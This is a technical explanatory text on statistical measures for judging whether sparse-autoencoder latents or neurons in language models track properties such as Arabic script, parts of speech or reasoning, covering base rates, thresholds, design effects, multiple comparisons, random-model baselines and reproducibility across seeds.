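By convention, a $d$ of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In their main experiments, Ma and colleagues took the 100 latents with the highest $d$ in each set-up, and the latents' average $d$ ranged from 0.68 to 1.04 across set-ups. Whether such latents track reasoning is a separate question. Even a large $d$ can leave considerable overlap between the two groups. If both had Gaussian activations with the same spread, a $d$ of 1.04 would correspond to a ROC-AUC of 0.77, so the non-reasoning text would still have the higher activation in nearly a quarter of random pairs. Ma and colleagues also ranked latents by ROC-AUC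 and by the ratio of activation frequencies, and got consistent results.

The *variance explained by a label* is the share of all variation in activation that lies between the groups rather than inside them:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\sum_g n_g (\bar a_g - \bar a)^2}{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}.$$

Here $g$ runs over the groups and $i$ over the tokens. The measure is 0.42 for the example. With two groups, it equals the square of the Pearson correlation between activation and label, and that correlation is 0.65 here. The measure extends to any number of groups, so a researcher can test whether language or domain accounts for more of a feature's behaviour. A handful of very strong activations can distort that comparison because the differences are squared. A label with thousands of values can also distort it, because such a label will explain some variance even if the values are assigned at random.

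### Spread over the vocabulary

Some features respond to one word and others to a broad range, and it's possible to measure this without any label beyond the identity of the token. Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, do so with *token entropy*. They add up a neuron's activation on each distinct token $d$, divide by the corpus size $N$, turn the results into shares, and take the entropy:

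$$\mu_d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i:\,d_i = d} a_i, \qquad p_d = \frac{\mu_d}{\sum_{d'} \mu_{d'}}, \qquad H_{\text{token}} = -\sum_d p_d \log p_d .$$

A neuron that fires only on the token "on" has an entropy of zero, while one whose activation is shared equally among 1,000 tokens has an entropy of $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$. The maximum is the logarithm of the vocabulary size. Takahashi and colleagues describe $\mu_d$ as the mean response to token $d$, but their formula divides by the length of the whole corpus instead of the number of times $d$ occurs. Common tokens therefore count for more, and a neuron with the same activation everywhere would score below the maximum.

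Takahashi and colleagues used token entropy to compare ordinary transformers with ones in which all but the last two layers keep only the 64 largest values at each token. In the ordinary 24-layer model, entropy was about 9.3 to 9.5 in the earliest layers, dropped sharply around layers 5 to 7, and rose to between 8 and 9 near the output. In the constrained models it stayed between 6 and 7 until the last two layers. They interpret the lower entropy as stronger specialization. Some of the difference may come from the limit itself, since keeping 64 values means the average neuron can be active on only about 6% of tokens in a model with 1,024 values per layer and 3% in one with 2,048, which is consistent with the wider model's lower entropy.

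Ma and colleagues used a similar entropy and a simpler measure, the *token concentration ratio*, which is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on the 30 tokens that activate it most. In Gemma-3-4B-Instruct, an open Google model, latents in the middle layers had lower concentration and higher entropy than those in the early or late layers, so they depended less on particular tokens.

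None of these numbers measures whether the tokens are related. A latent that spreads its activation over 1,000 Arabic tokens has the same token entropy as one that spreads it over 1,000 unrelated tokens. Takahashi and colleagues try to fill this gap with *semantic entropy*. They take the tokens on which a neuron is strongly active, compute the cosine similarity of every pair of their embeddings (the vectors that stand for the tokens), sort the similarities into bins, and take the entropy over the bins. A low value is meant to indicate that the tokens are related, but it only requires the similarities to be alike. If the tokens were all unrelated, with similarities close to zero, most pairs would land in the same bin and the entropy would also be low. Reporting the average similarity as well would help tell the two cases apart.

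### The same feature in a different corpus

Now suppose that half of the million tokens are Arabic, and that the feature fires at exactly the same rates as before, on 90% of Arabic tokens and 1% of others. It fires on 450,000 Arabic tokens and 5,000 others, so its precision is 0.99. The feature hasn't changed, but several of the measures have:

| Measure | 1% Arabic | 50% Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.90 |
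| False-positive rate | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Ratio of activation frequencies | 90 | 90 |
| ROC-AUC | 0.945 | 0.945 |
| Precision | 0.48 | 0.99 |
| F1 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| Mutual information (nats) | 0.035 of 0.056 | 0.499 of 0.693 |
| Variance explained | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| Cohen's d | 8.6 | 4.0 |

The share of tokens that have the property is its *base rate*. Precision can be calculated from the base rate and the ratio of activation frequencies. In the first corpus, the odds that a random token is Arabic are 1 to 99. When the feature fires, these odds are multiplied by 90, which gives 0.91 to 1, or a precision of 0.48. In the second corpus, the odds rise from 1 to 1 to 90 to 1. A reader can convert a published precision to another corpus in the same way if the paper states the base rate and if the firing rates stay the same.

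Cohen's $d$ changes in the opposite direction to precision. The feature's activation has a standard deviation of 0.30 on Arabic tokens and 0.10 on other tokens. The pooled standard deviation weights each group by its size, so it rises from 0.10 to 0.22 when Arabic makes up half of the corpus, and $d$ falls by more than half. Two research groups studying the same feature in these two corpora could disagree about which one shows the stronger link with Arabic if one group used precision and the other used $d$.

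Measures that don't depend on the base rate aren't necessarily better. In the first corpus, ROC-AUC is a high 0.945 even though most firings are on text that isn't Arabic. For a rare property, ROC-AUC can also stay high when many labels are wrong. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* proposes two sanity checks for any measure, a missing-labels test and an extra-labels test. The idea is that a reliable measure should pass both, though passing doesn't prove it reliable. Of precision, recall, ROC-AUC and F1, only F1 falls a long way in both tests on the first corpus. Deleting half of the Arabic labels at random leaves recall at 0.90 and lowers ROC-AUC only to 0.943, but it halves precision to 0.24 and lowers F1 to 0.38. Adding 10,000 false Arabic labels at random instead leaves precision at 0.48, but it lowers recall to 0.46, ROC-AUC to 0.72 and F1 to 0.47.

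Using the natural base rate also causes problems, as Bricken and colleagues found in 2023. They had the language model Claude 2 write an explanation of each latent and then use it to predict the latent's activation on sixty examples. Most of the examples came from text where the latent fired or text that contained its strongest tokens in other contexts, and only ten were random. To correct for this, they reweighted the examples to match how often each kind occurs in ordinary text. But their latents typically fire on between one token in a thousand and one in a million, so almost all of the weight went to the random examples, where the latent almost never fired. An explanation could score well by predicting zero nearly everywhere, and even a low rate of false positives greatly reduced its score. Many latents scored close to zero.

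A balanced sample can show whether a feature's activations separate two kinds of text. Working out how likely ordinary text is to have a property when the feature fires also requires the property's natural base rate, and estimating that for a rare property takes a very large sample.

### Thresholds and weights

So far, any activation above zero has counted as a firing. Suppose that 7,000 of the Arabic firings and 300 of the others are stronger than 2. These stronger firings average 5, and the rest average 0.5. Raising the threshold to 2 increases precision from 0.48 to 0.96 and lowers recall from 0.90 to 0.70, so F1 rises from 0.62 to 0.81.

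Raising the threshold clearly improves F1 but slightly lowers mutual information, from 0.0350 to 0.0343 nats, because removing 2,000 true firings loses slightly more information than removing 9,600 false ones adds. Keeping three levels (silent, weak and strong) gives 0.042 nats, more than either threshold, because a single threshold merges two of these levels. It is sensible to report precision and recall at several thresholds. If a researcher picks the threshold that gives the best score, that score needs to be checked on fresh text.

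Another option is to weight each token by its activation, as with the "French" latent:

$$P_w = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{Arabic}} a_i}{\sum_i a_i} = \frac{7{,}000 \times 5 + 2{,}000 \times 0.5}{7{,}300 \times 5 + 11{,}600 \times 0.5} \approx 0.85 .$$

One measure is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on Arabic. It avoids an arbitrary cut-off, but it can hide how often the feature fires falsely. Arabic accounts for 85% of this feature's activation but only 48% of its firings, and the other 52% are false.

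### From tokens to documents

Many labels, such as "toxic" or "contains reasoning", apply to a whole text, but a feature has a separate activation at each token. Researchers therefore pool the activations into one number per text, usually their maximum, mean or sum.

Taking the maximum activation over a passage suits a cue that may occur only once, but it makes false positives more common. At a false-positive rate of 1% per token, a passage of 64 non-Arabic tokens has a $1 - 0.99^{64} \approx 47\%$ chance of at least one firing, if the firings are independent. Nearly every Arabic passage of that length will also contain a firing, so the ratio of activation frequencies falls from 90 for tokens to about 2 for passages. With the threshold at 2, the chance for the non-Arabic passage is about 2%. In real text, false firings tend to cluster, so fewer passages contain one than this calculation suggests.

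Ma and colleagues chose the maximum because it keeps the most salient activation and is less sensitive to text length or to repetition of the same cue. A longer text still has more chances to contain a high value, but they also cut their texts into pieces of 64 tokens.

The mean activation of the Arabic feature is 90 times as high on Arabic as on other text, whatever the length of the text. But the mean is low for rare cues, even strong ones. A latent that fires once in 64 tokens, with a strength of 5, has a mean of only 0.08. The sum grows with length, so a long text can score high even if the feature rarely fires on it. If every firing has a strength of 1, an Arabic passage of 64 tokens has an expected sum of about 58, and an English document of 6,400 tokens has one of 64.

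Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, tested several of these choices on Gemma 2 models. They summed each latent's activations over a text, sometimes keeping only the 20 or 50 strongest latents at each token. In some runs, they then converted each sum to 1 if it exceeded 1 and to 0 otherwise. A simple classifier used these values to predict labels such as toxicity. Summing all latents and converting the sums to zeros and ones beat both baselines, one using word counts and the other using the model's vector at the last token. Keeping only the 50 strongest latents without converting the sums sometimes did slightly better, but converting the sums after keeping only the strongest latents could make results worse.

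These scores come from classifiers that can combine thousands of latents, so they don't show which kind of pooling is best for judging a single latent. A cut-off on a sum can also give odd results. With the cut-off that Gallifant and colleagues used, a latent with an activation of 0.02 on each of 100 tokens counts as active, but one that fires once at 0.9 doesn't.

### The Arabic-script latent of 2023

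In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues applied several of these measures to a latent from their one-layer transformer. The latent seemed to respond to Arabic script, which is also used to write Farsi and Urdu. Their study shows that measuring the link takes a lot of work even when the property is easy to define.

They needed a label that a program could compute for tens of millions of tokens. Their *proxy* for the property is a log-likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a string $s$ is in Arabic script with how probable it is in the whole dataset:

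$$\log \frac{P(s \mid \text{Arabic})}{P(s)} = \log \frac{P(\text{Arabic} \mid s)}{P(\text{Arabic})}.$$

The right-hand side follows from Bayes' rule and is much easier to estimate. Arabic characters occupy their own blocks in Unicode, the standard that numbers the characters of the world's scripts. The researchers set $P(\text{Arabic} \mid s)$ to 1 if the string $s$ consists entirely of these characters, and to $10^{-10}$ otherwise. They took the highest score over strings of different lengths ending at the token, so that the score could reflect earlier context.

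Arabic script made up 0.13% of the tokens, so a fully Arabic string scores about 6.6 and any other string about $-16.4$. For whole characters, the ratio is therefore effectively a yes-or-no label. Intermediate values come only from tokens that hold part of a character. For these, the researchers sampled occurrences and counted how often they were in Arabic script.

Arabic script accounted for 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. Its base rate was 0.13%, so the latent fires about 3,300 times as often on Arabic script as on other text. The invented feature from earlier, which had a ratio of 90, would have had a precision of only 10% on this corpus.

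The 81% is an average over very different levels of activation. When the latent was barely active, 25% of tokens were in Arabic script, compared with 98% when its activation was above 5. Even 25% is about 190 times the base rate, so weak activations carry information, but most are on tokens classified by the proxy as something else. Bricken and colleagues offer three explanations. The proxy may be wrong, since it counts spaces, punctuation and line breaks inside Arabic text as not Arabic. Weak activations may reflect uncertainty in the model, in which case they could mean "possibly Arabic" and should be wrong fairly often. Or the SAE may have too few latents, so that features without their own latent appear as weak activations of others. They don't establish how much each contributes. They argue that strong activations matter most, because in a one-layer model a latent's effect on the next-token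 scores grows roughly in proportion to its activation. Weighted by strength, most of the latent's activation was on Arabic script.

The latent also failed to fire on some Arabic text, including five occurrences of the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the") among randomly chosen examples. Another Arabic-specific latent fired in exactly those places. When the tokenizer had split a character into several tokens, the latent typically fired on the last one, and a different latent fired on the first. So low recall for one latent doesn't mean the SAE as a whole has missed the property, and it makes sense to measure recall for a group of latents as well.

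Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the latent's activation and the thresholded proxy was 0.74, so the proxy accounts for about 55% of the variance in activation (0.74 squared). Errors in the proxy could explain the rest. For a latent that responds to DNA sequences, the correlation was 0.8, and the latent detected the sequences better than the proxy, which missed those that contained spaces, punctuation or missing letters.

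Bricken and colleagues also looked for a single neuron that responded to Arabic script as the latent did. The neuron whose activations correlated best with the latent's responded to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic script was only a small part of that mixture. In a second transformer, trained from a different random seed, they found a latent whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with the original's. At low activations, this second latent was more specific to Arabic script than the original.

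They acknowledge that they chose this latent, and the others they studied in detail, because the latents' contexts were easy to define by characters. One of their examples of a more typical latent responds to text about fantasy games, which no list of characters can pick out.

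## Could the link be due to chance or to the choice of features?

The Arabic-script latent's correlation of 0.74 over 40 million tokens is far too strong to be due to chance. Most links between features and properties are much weaker, and researchers often find them by searching thousands of features for the best match. A weak link found this way may result from the particular documents in the corpus or the number of features searched, and may disappear on new text.

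### A million tokens can carry the information of 20,000

In a hypothetical corpus of 1,000 documents, half of them legal, each document has 1,000 tokens. A latent fires on 2.0% of the tokens in the legal documents and 1.5% of the tokens in the others. If the tokens were independent, this difference of 0.5 percentage points would have a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of 0.026 points. The difference would then be 19 standard errors from zero, which would be overwhelming evidence that it isn't due to chance.

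But tokens in one document are not independent, because they share an author, a topic and a format. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the latent's values at two random tokens of the same document. With $m$ tokens per document, the variance of an average grows by a factor called the *design effect*. For $\rho = 0.05$, it is

$$1 + (m-1)\rho = 1 + 999 \times 0.05 \approx 51 .$$

The million tokens therefore carry about as much information as 20,000 independent ones. The standard error grows by a factor of $\sqrt{51} \approx 7.1$, so the difference is only 2.7 standard errors from zero.

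Longer documents add little evidence. At this $\rho$, a document of any length counts as at most $1/\rho = 20$ independent tokens, so a million tokens from ten books would count as about 200.

The full design effect applies to labels that belong to whole documents, such as domain. It is usually smaller for labels that vary within a document, such as "noun". If a document raises a latent's activation equally on nouns and other words, the difference between them doesn't change.

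The researcher can fix this by resampling whole documents. They draw 1,000 documents at random from the original 1,000, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. They then recompute the precision, or whatever measure they are using, and repeat both steps a thousand times. The middle 95% of the results gives a confidence interval without the need to estimate $\rho$. This takes little computation if they have stored the four counts for each document, because they only have to add them up again each time. The method needs a good number of documents, and ten books would not be enough.

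### Testing every latent against every tag

An SAE with 16,384 latents and a treebank with 17 parts of speech give 278,528 pairs to test. If no latent were linked to any part of speech, about 13,900 pairs would still pass a test at the usual 5% level.

In a famous example of this mistake from neuroscience, researchers in 2009 put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis, with no correction for the number of tests, found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. Méloux and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on a language model in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. They gave random weights to BERT, an older Google model, and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. They then correlated the main directions of variation in each layer with the sentiment of the sentences. Some of the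 correlations had p-values below 0.05, although the network had not been trained. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there is no link.) They deliberately didn't correct for the number of tests, and they don't expect these correlations to remain significant after a correction.

The *Bonferroni* correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Here, a pair passes only if its p-value is below $1.8 \times 10^{-7}$, which requires a difference of about 5.2 standard errors. The chance of even one false pass is then at most 5%, but many links that are real but weak fail.

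The *false-discovery-rate* correction, which Benjamini and Hochberg proposed in 1995, instead limits the expected share of false links among those that pass. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{278{,}528} \times 0.05 ,$$

and accepts the first $k$ pairs. If 10,000 pairs have p-values of 0.0017 or less, they all pass, because the limit for $k = 10{,}000$ is 0.0018. Luck alone would produce about 470 p-values that low, so fewer than 5% of the accepted links are likely to be false. This makes sense for a survey of which latents respond to which tags. For a claim about one latent picked out of the whole set, Bonferroni is safer.

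The usual guarantee assumes that the tests are independent or positively related, which may not hold exactly because tags exclude one another. A stricter version allows any kind of dependence but divides the limits by about 13.

Correcting for multiple comparisons doesn't fix p-values that were wrong to begin with. Treating tokens as independent puts the legal latent 19 standard errors from zero, so it passes every test here, but with the right standard error it fails Bonferroni by a wide margin.

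### Significant but tiny

With enough text, even a very small correlation can be statistically significant. At the same design effect, 100 million tokens are equivalent to about 2 million independent ones, and a correlation of 0.004 is 5.6 standard errors from zero. This correlation passes the Bonferroni test but explains only 0.0016% of the variance in the latent's activation.

Hardly any feature has a correlation of exactly zero with nouns. Nouns differ from other words in length, frequency and position, so a feature that responds slightly to any of these will correlate with nouns. In a large enough corpus, nearly every correlation between a feature and a linguistic category will therefore be statistically significant, and the p-value will mostly reflect how much text the researcher used. The effect size, with its confidence interval, is a better measure of the link.

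### The best of thousands

Suppose a researcher has only 300 labelled texts and picks the latent, out of 16,384, whose activation correlates best with the label. With 300 texts, the standard error of a correlation is about $1/\sqrt{300} \approx 0.058$. The largest of 16,384 independent Gaussian draws is typically about 3.95 standard deviations above the mean. So even if no latent has any link with the label, the chosen one will have a correlation of about 0.23.

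It is more realistic to assume that some links are real. If the true correlations vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05, the feature with the strongest correlation will show about 0.30 on these texts but only about 0.13 on new ones, because more than half of the first figure is due to chance.

*Held-out evaluation* removes this bias. The researcher chooses the latent, the threshold and the wording of the label using one set of documents, then computes the score once on another set. The data has to be split by document, because a random split of tokens would put parts of the same document in both sets. If the researcher tries another latent after a disappointing score, the second set has become part of the selection.

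But testing on new text can't rule out every kind of luck. A random direction in a model's vectors might happen to separate French from English, and it would then separate them on new text too. An SAE with tens of thousands of latents has many chances to contain such a direction, so we also need to know how well random features do.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3-8B while holding some of the weights at or near random values. On several standard benchmarks, these partly random SAEs scored close to fully trained ones. One benchmark classifies texts using the single latent that best separates those with a property, such as a topic, a language or positive sentiment, from those without it. Average accuracy was 0.69 for the partly random SAEs and 0.72 for the fully trained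 ones.

The closeness depends on which part is random. In one version, training could move each decoder direction as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. This constraint is loose, because a unit vector can satisfy it and still have a component of 0.6 in a learned direction, whereas two random directions in Gemma 2 2B typically have a similarity of about 0.02. In another version, the decoder was fully random, but the encoder, which determines when a latent fires, was still learned.

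The most relevant version for activation statistics has a random encoder, so training could adjust only the thresholds and the decoder. With 225 latents active per token, the best single latent in this version reached an accuracy of 0.65, against 0.70 for the trained SAE and 0.50 for guessing. Random encoder weights, with 73,728 latents to choose from, were therefore enough to get about three quarters of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. The random encoder did much worse on interpretability. Only about 30% of its latents had explanations that scored above 0.7, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that a large SAE will always contain some latents that fit a concept by chance. A single latent that predicts a label fairly well is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has learned anything about that label.

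### What each comparison rules out

Using random weights is one of several *null comparisons*, which repeat an analysis after removing whatever the researcher thinks is responsible for the link. Each comparison removes something different, so a link that holds up under one may not hold up under another.

| Comparison | What it keeps | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Labels exchanged between documents | the activations | luck in the sample and in the search |
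| One random label per word type | the identity of each word | a classifier that has only memorised words |
| Shuffled text | the words of each document | a response that doesn't depend on word order |
| Randomly rotated neurons | the information in the layer | a match that most directions would give |
| Transformer with random weights | the text and the architecture | a match that needs no learning |

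The simplest test for chance is to shuffle the labels. For domain, the researcher shuffles the labels among the documents. For parts of speech, they can pair each document's activations with another document's tags. They should rerun the whole search each time, so that they compare the best latent on the real labels with the best latent on the shuffled ones.

Hewitt and Liang introduced *control tasks* in 2019 to test classifiers that predict a label from a model's vectors. In these tasks, each word type has one random tag throughout the corpus, so every "cat" might count as a verb and every "of" as a noun. A classifier can predict these tags only by memorising the tag for each word. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on real tags minus the accuracy on random ones, and it was low for some part-of-speech classifiers. A classifier that combines thousands of latents could easily have the same problem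 if many of them respond to single words. A classifier that uses only one latent can memorise much less.

Shuffling the words of a text also tests whether a feature responds to single words, but does so by changing the model's input. It can also help to show how long a feature's signal lasts. If a latent fires just as often on shuffled legal documents as on the originals, legal vocabulary is enough to explain the link. If it stops firing, the result is harder to interpret, because shuffled text is unlike anything in the training data and may disturb the model in other ways.

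The rotated baseline comes from Gurnee and colleagues, who used it to find neurons that recur across models. They multiplied a layer's activations by a random matrix, which turns the neurons into the same number of random mixtures. If $\rho_{i,j}$ is the correlation of neuron $i$ with neuron $j$ of another model $m$, and $\bar\rho_{i,j}$ is its correlation with mixture $j$, the excess correlation is

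$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M}\Big(\max_j \rho_{i,j} - \max_j \bar\rho_{i,j}\Big),$$

averaged over the set $M$ of other models. Both terms take a maximum, so the luck of picking the best of many affects both and largely cancels. The same method works for a property: compare the best neuron with the best of equally many mixtures. It only tests single neurons, since a classifier that uses the whole layer can simply undo the mixing. It is also a bit generous to neurons with rare, strong activations. A mixture of thousands of neurons tends to have a near-Gaussian distribution, which can't follow a rare yes-or-no label closely.

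### Transformers that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. Some copies had new weights drawn with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and others were the original models before their first training step. For each of 100 latents per SAE, a language model wrote an explanation and then tried to use it to identify the tokens on which the latent fired.

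On the largest model, the scores for trained and random transformers overlapped. On small models, the random ones scored lower, as Bricken and colleagues had found for their one-layer transformer in 2023. As a further control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's vector with fresh noise every time the token appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance.

This control suggests that an SAE can find latents for single words, which are very easy to explain, even if the transformer has learned nothing. In a random transformer, each token still starts out with the same vector every time it appears, and much of that vector survives in the residual stream. Token entropy supports this explanation, since it rose from layer to layer in the trained models, as latents came to depend less on particular tokens, but was generally lower in the random models and didn't rise in the same way.

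Méloux and colleagues turn the comparison into a formal test. The researcher repeats the analysis on $B$ random models, records a score $T_b$ for each, and compares these with the score $T_{\text{obs}}$ of the trained model:

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1} .$$

With 20 random models, the smallest possible p-value is $1/21 \approx 0.048$. Testing all 278,528 pairs separately with a Bonferroni correction would take 5.6 million random models. Letting $T$ be the best score in the whole search is much easier, since it leaves a single test and also accounts for the selection.

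They applied the test to classifiers trained on BERT, comparing it with 100 random copies. For the sentiment of film reviews, every layer of the trained model did far better than guessing, but no layer was distinguishable from the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies, and by much less than they beat a baseline that always predicts the most common tag.

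The other layers may still contain information about parts of speech. Méloux and colleagues point out that a word's identity is a strong clue to its part of speech, and that this information passes through random layers. A random transformer is the right comparison for the claim that a model has *learned to compute* a property, but it is too strict for the weaker claim that the model's activations *contain* information about that property.

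### Would another SAE contain the same latent?

A link can pass all of these tests and still belong to a latent that exists in only one SAE. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs to maximize average similarity, once using encoder weights and once using decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

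42% of latents were shared between SAEs with 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia-160M, and 30% between SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. Training more SAEs raised the share of latents with a counterpart only slowly. With nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. Some unmatched latents were still interpretable. One activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.87, but its nearest partner in the other SAE activated on fragments of words.

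Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each on GPT-2 and measured how often each latent reappeared in the other runs. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of them. 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Latents look much more reproducible here than in Paulo and Belrose's work, but the two results don't conflict, because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions and used a different model and a smaller SAE.

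The latents that rarely reappeared also fired less often, on 0.18% of tokens against 0.44% for the stable ones. They tended to respond to surface patterns, and 39% of their explanations mentioned substrings, compared with 11% for stable latents. Removing them did little harm to the reconstruction, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them as stable latents.

Stability depends heavily on the training method. With the basic sparsity penalty, only 0.3% of latents were unstable, but the SAE explained 83% of the variance in the model's vectors, compared with 89% for a TopK SAE with about as many active latents. Very small SAEs can also be stable. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) trained an SAE with 15 latents from five seeds, and on average 93% of the latents matched. *Aligned Training* (2026) made SAEs from different seeds more alike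 with a constraint that ties each latent's encoder weights to its decoder direction.

More data also helps, up to a point. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. Only 2% of latents strictly matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. Reconstruction was close to the reference's by 25 million tokens, so good reconstruction doesn't show that the latents have settled. In the GPT-2 experiments, the unstable share levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens.

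Latents may differ between seeds partly because the same subspace can be described with different sets of directions, just as a flat map can be described with different pairs of axes. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from 100 known directions in a 32-dimensional space and placed 20 of them in a single plane. SAEs from different seeds nearly always agreed on the other 80 directions, but latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The unstable latents in GPT-2, like dense latents, also span much the same subspace in every run but divide it up differently. This can't account for every unstable latent, as Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge, but it means that an unstable latent isn't necessarily noise.

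When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, some explanations still scored highly, but the share of latents that recurred across seeds fell sharply. Recurrence, unlike a high explanation score, is therefore some evidence that a latent isn't something any network would produce from the same text. A latent that recurs could still be incomplete or wrong. On artificial data where some directions were much rarer than others, Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs recovered almost only the most frequent ones, so several SAEs could find the same directions and all miss the rest.

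Anyone who reports that a latent tracks nouns should repeat the whole search on SAEs trained from a few other seeds and report how much the best score varies. If the score stays similar but the latent's direction changes from run to run, nouns are linked to a region of the model's activation space, and the individual latent is only one way of describing that region.

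## Do features correspond to grammatical categories or to particular words?

A feature that fires on "the", "a" and "an" might respond to determiners in general or only to those three words, and the two are very hard to tell apart in English text. If the three words make up 80% of the determiners in a corpus (an invented figure) and the feature fires on nothing else, its recall for "determiner" is 0.80 and its precision is 1, for an F1 of 0.89. The score would be the same if the model had no category of determiners and the feature just grouped three common words.

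Whether a feature could cover a category by responding to a short list of words depends on the category. Determiners, conjunctions and prepositions are *closed classes*, with a small and nearly fixed membership. Nouns, verbs and adjectives are *open classes*, which gain new members all the time, so a feature that responds to only a short list of words can't cover them. But a large group of features could, if each one responded to a few of the words.

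### Neurons that detect tokens

In their 2023 study of OPT, Voita and colleagues used a strict test for features that respond to particular words. They first picked neurons for which one to five tokens accounted for at least 95% of the activations. From each neuron's tokens, they kept only those on which it fired at least 95% of the time. If the remaining tokens still accounted for at least 95% of the neuron's activations, they called the neuron a *token detector*.

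For example, a neuron might fire 700 times on " school", 200 times on " schools", 70 times on " School" and 30 times on other tokens. The three listed tokens account for 97% of its firings, so it passes the first step. But if it fires on only 60% of occurrences of " School", that token no longer counts, the other two account for only 90%, and the neuron fails.

The largest model, OPT-66B, had 5,351 token detectors, or roughly 0.2% of its feed-forward neurons. The detectors in any one layer covered at most about 1,500 tokens, but those in all layers together covered over 10,000, because each layer mostly covered tokens that earlier layers had not. For sequences of two and three tokens, Voita and colleagues again found more specialised neurons in larger models, and the gap between large and small models was wider than for single tokens.

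Most detectors responded to variants of one word. One fired on "school", "schools" and "schooling", and another on "he", "him" and "himself", with and without capitals. The second list is close to a grammatical category, since it contains most forms of one pronoun. Passing the test shows that the surrounding text makes little difference to whether a neuron fires on its words. The words could still form a grammatical category, since a neuron for "the", "a" and "an" could also pass. But a neuron that fires on nouns would have trouble with a word like "drink". If "drink" is a verb in 40% of its occurrences, the neuron will fire on only about 60% of them, and "drink" will fail the second step.

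SAE latents often depend on particular tokens too. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) tested how well input tokens predict which latents activate, and found that 76% of latents were activated by a single token. Ma and colleagues studied latents that were supposed to respond to reasoning. Depending on the set-up, between 30% and 78% of the top-ranked latents had more than half of their total activation on just 30 tokens. This criterion is much looser than 95% and leaves room for context to matter, but it means that a few words can account for much of the score of a latent selected for an abstract property.

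### Seventeen parts of speech in Llama-3-8B

Bondielli and colleagues tested 17 parts of speech. For every word of the GUM treebank, they took the residual stream at layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, near the end of the model, and encoded it with an SAE. For each part of speech, they trained a *probe*, here a logistic regression that separates words with that tag from all others. An L1 penalty, like the one in a basic SAE, pushed most of the probes' weights to zero.

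Even so, the noun probe gave non-zero weight to 10,043 latents. To find a smaller group, the researchers ranked the latents with positive weights and counted how many they needed to cover the category. If $T_c$ is the set of words with tag $c$ and $L_c^{(k)}$ is the set of the $k$ highest-ranked latents, the coverage is

$$\text{Cov}_c(k) = \frac{1}{|T_c|}\sum_{t \in T_c} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{some latent in } L_c^{(k)} \text{ fires on } t\big].$$

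The researchers chose the smallest $k$ that gave at least 95% coverage. The 17 groups together contained 498 different latents, 12% of which belonged to more than one group. A classifier that used only these latents tagged 87% of words correctly in cross-validation, about as many as one that used the full SAE. Accuracy fell to 69% when the researchers replaced half of the 498 with random latents, and to 24% when they replaced all of them.

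The groups are therefore useful in combination, but they are far from exclusive. On unseen text from the treebank, the researchers measured $M_{c,c'}$, the share of words with tag $c$ on which at least one latent from the group for tag $c'$ fires. They then computed the *distinctiveness* of each tag:

$$D(c) = \frac{M_{c,c}}{\sum_{c'} M_{c,c'}} .$$

The average was 0.27, compared with 0.06 if all 17 groups fired equally often. As written, the formula sums over the groups that fire on words of category $c$, so a value of 1 would mean that no group other than the one for $c$ fires on those words. The noun group, for example, could score 1 and still fire on verbs. Bondielli and colleagues describe a value of 1 slightly differently, as meaning that a group fires only on words of its own category.

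The sum is also the average number of groups that fire on a word with tag $c$, so it can be used to calculate how many wrong groups fire alongside the right one. The table gives this number for seven tags, along with group sizes, some of which come from multiplying published percentages and counts.

| Part of speech | Latents in group | Recall on unseen text | Distinctiveness | Other groups firing per word |
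|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating conjunction | 4 | 0.98 | 0.26 | 2.8 |
| Determiner | 11 | 0.98 | 0.35 | 1.8 |
| Preposition | 16 | 0.98 | 0.35 | 1.8 |
| Noun | 34 | 0.95 | 0.34 | 1.9 |
| Verb | 52 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 2.2 |
| Adjective | 81 | 0.94 | 0.31 | 2.2 |
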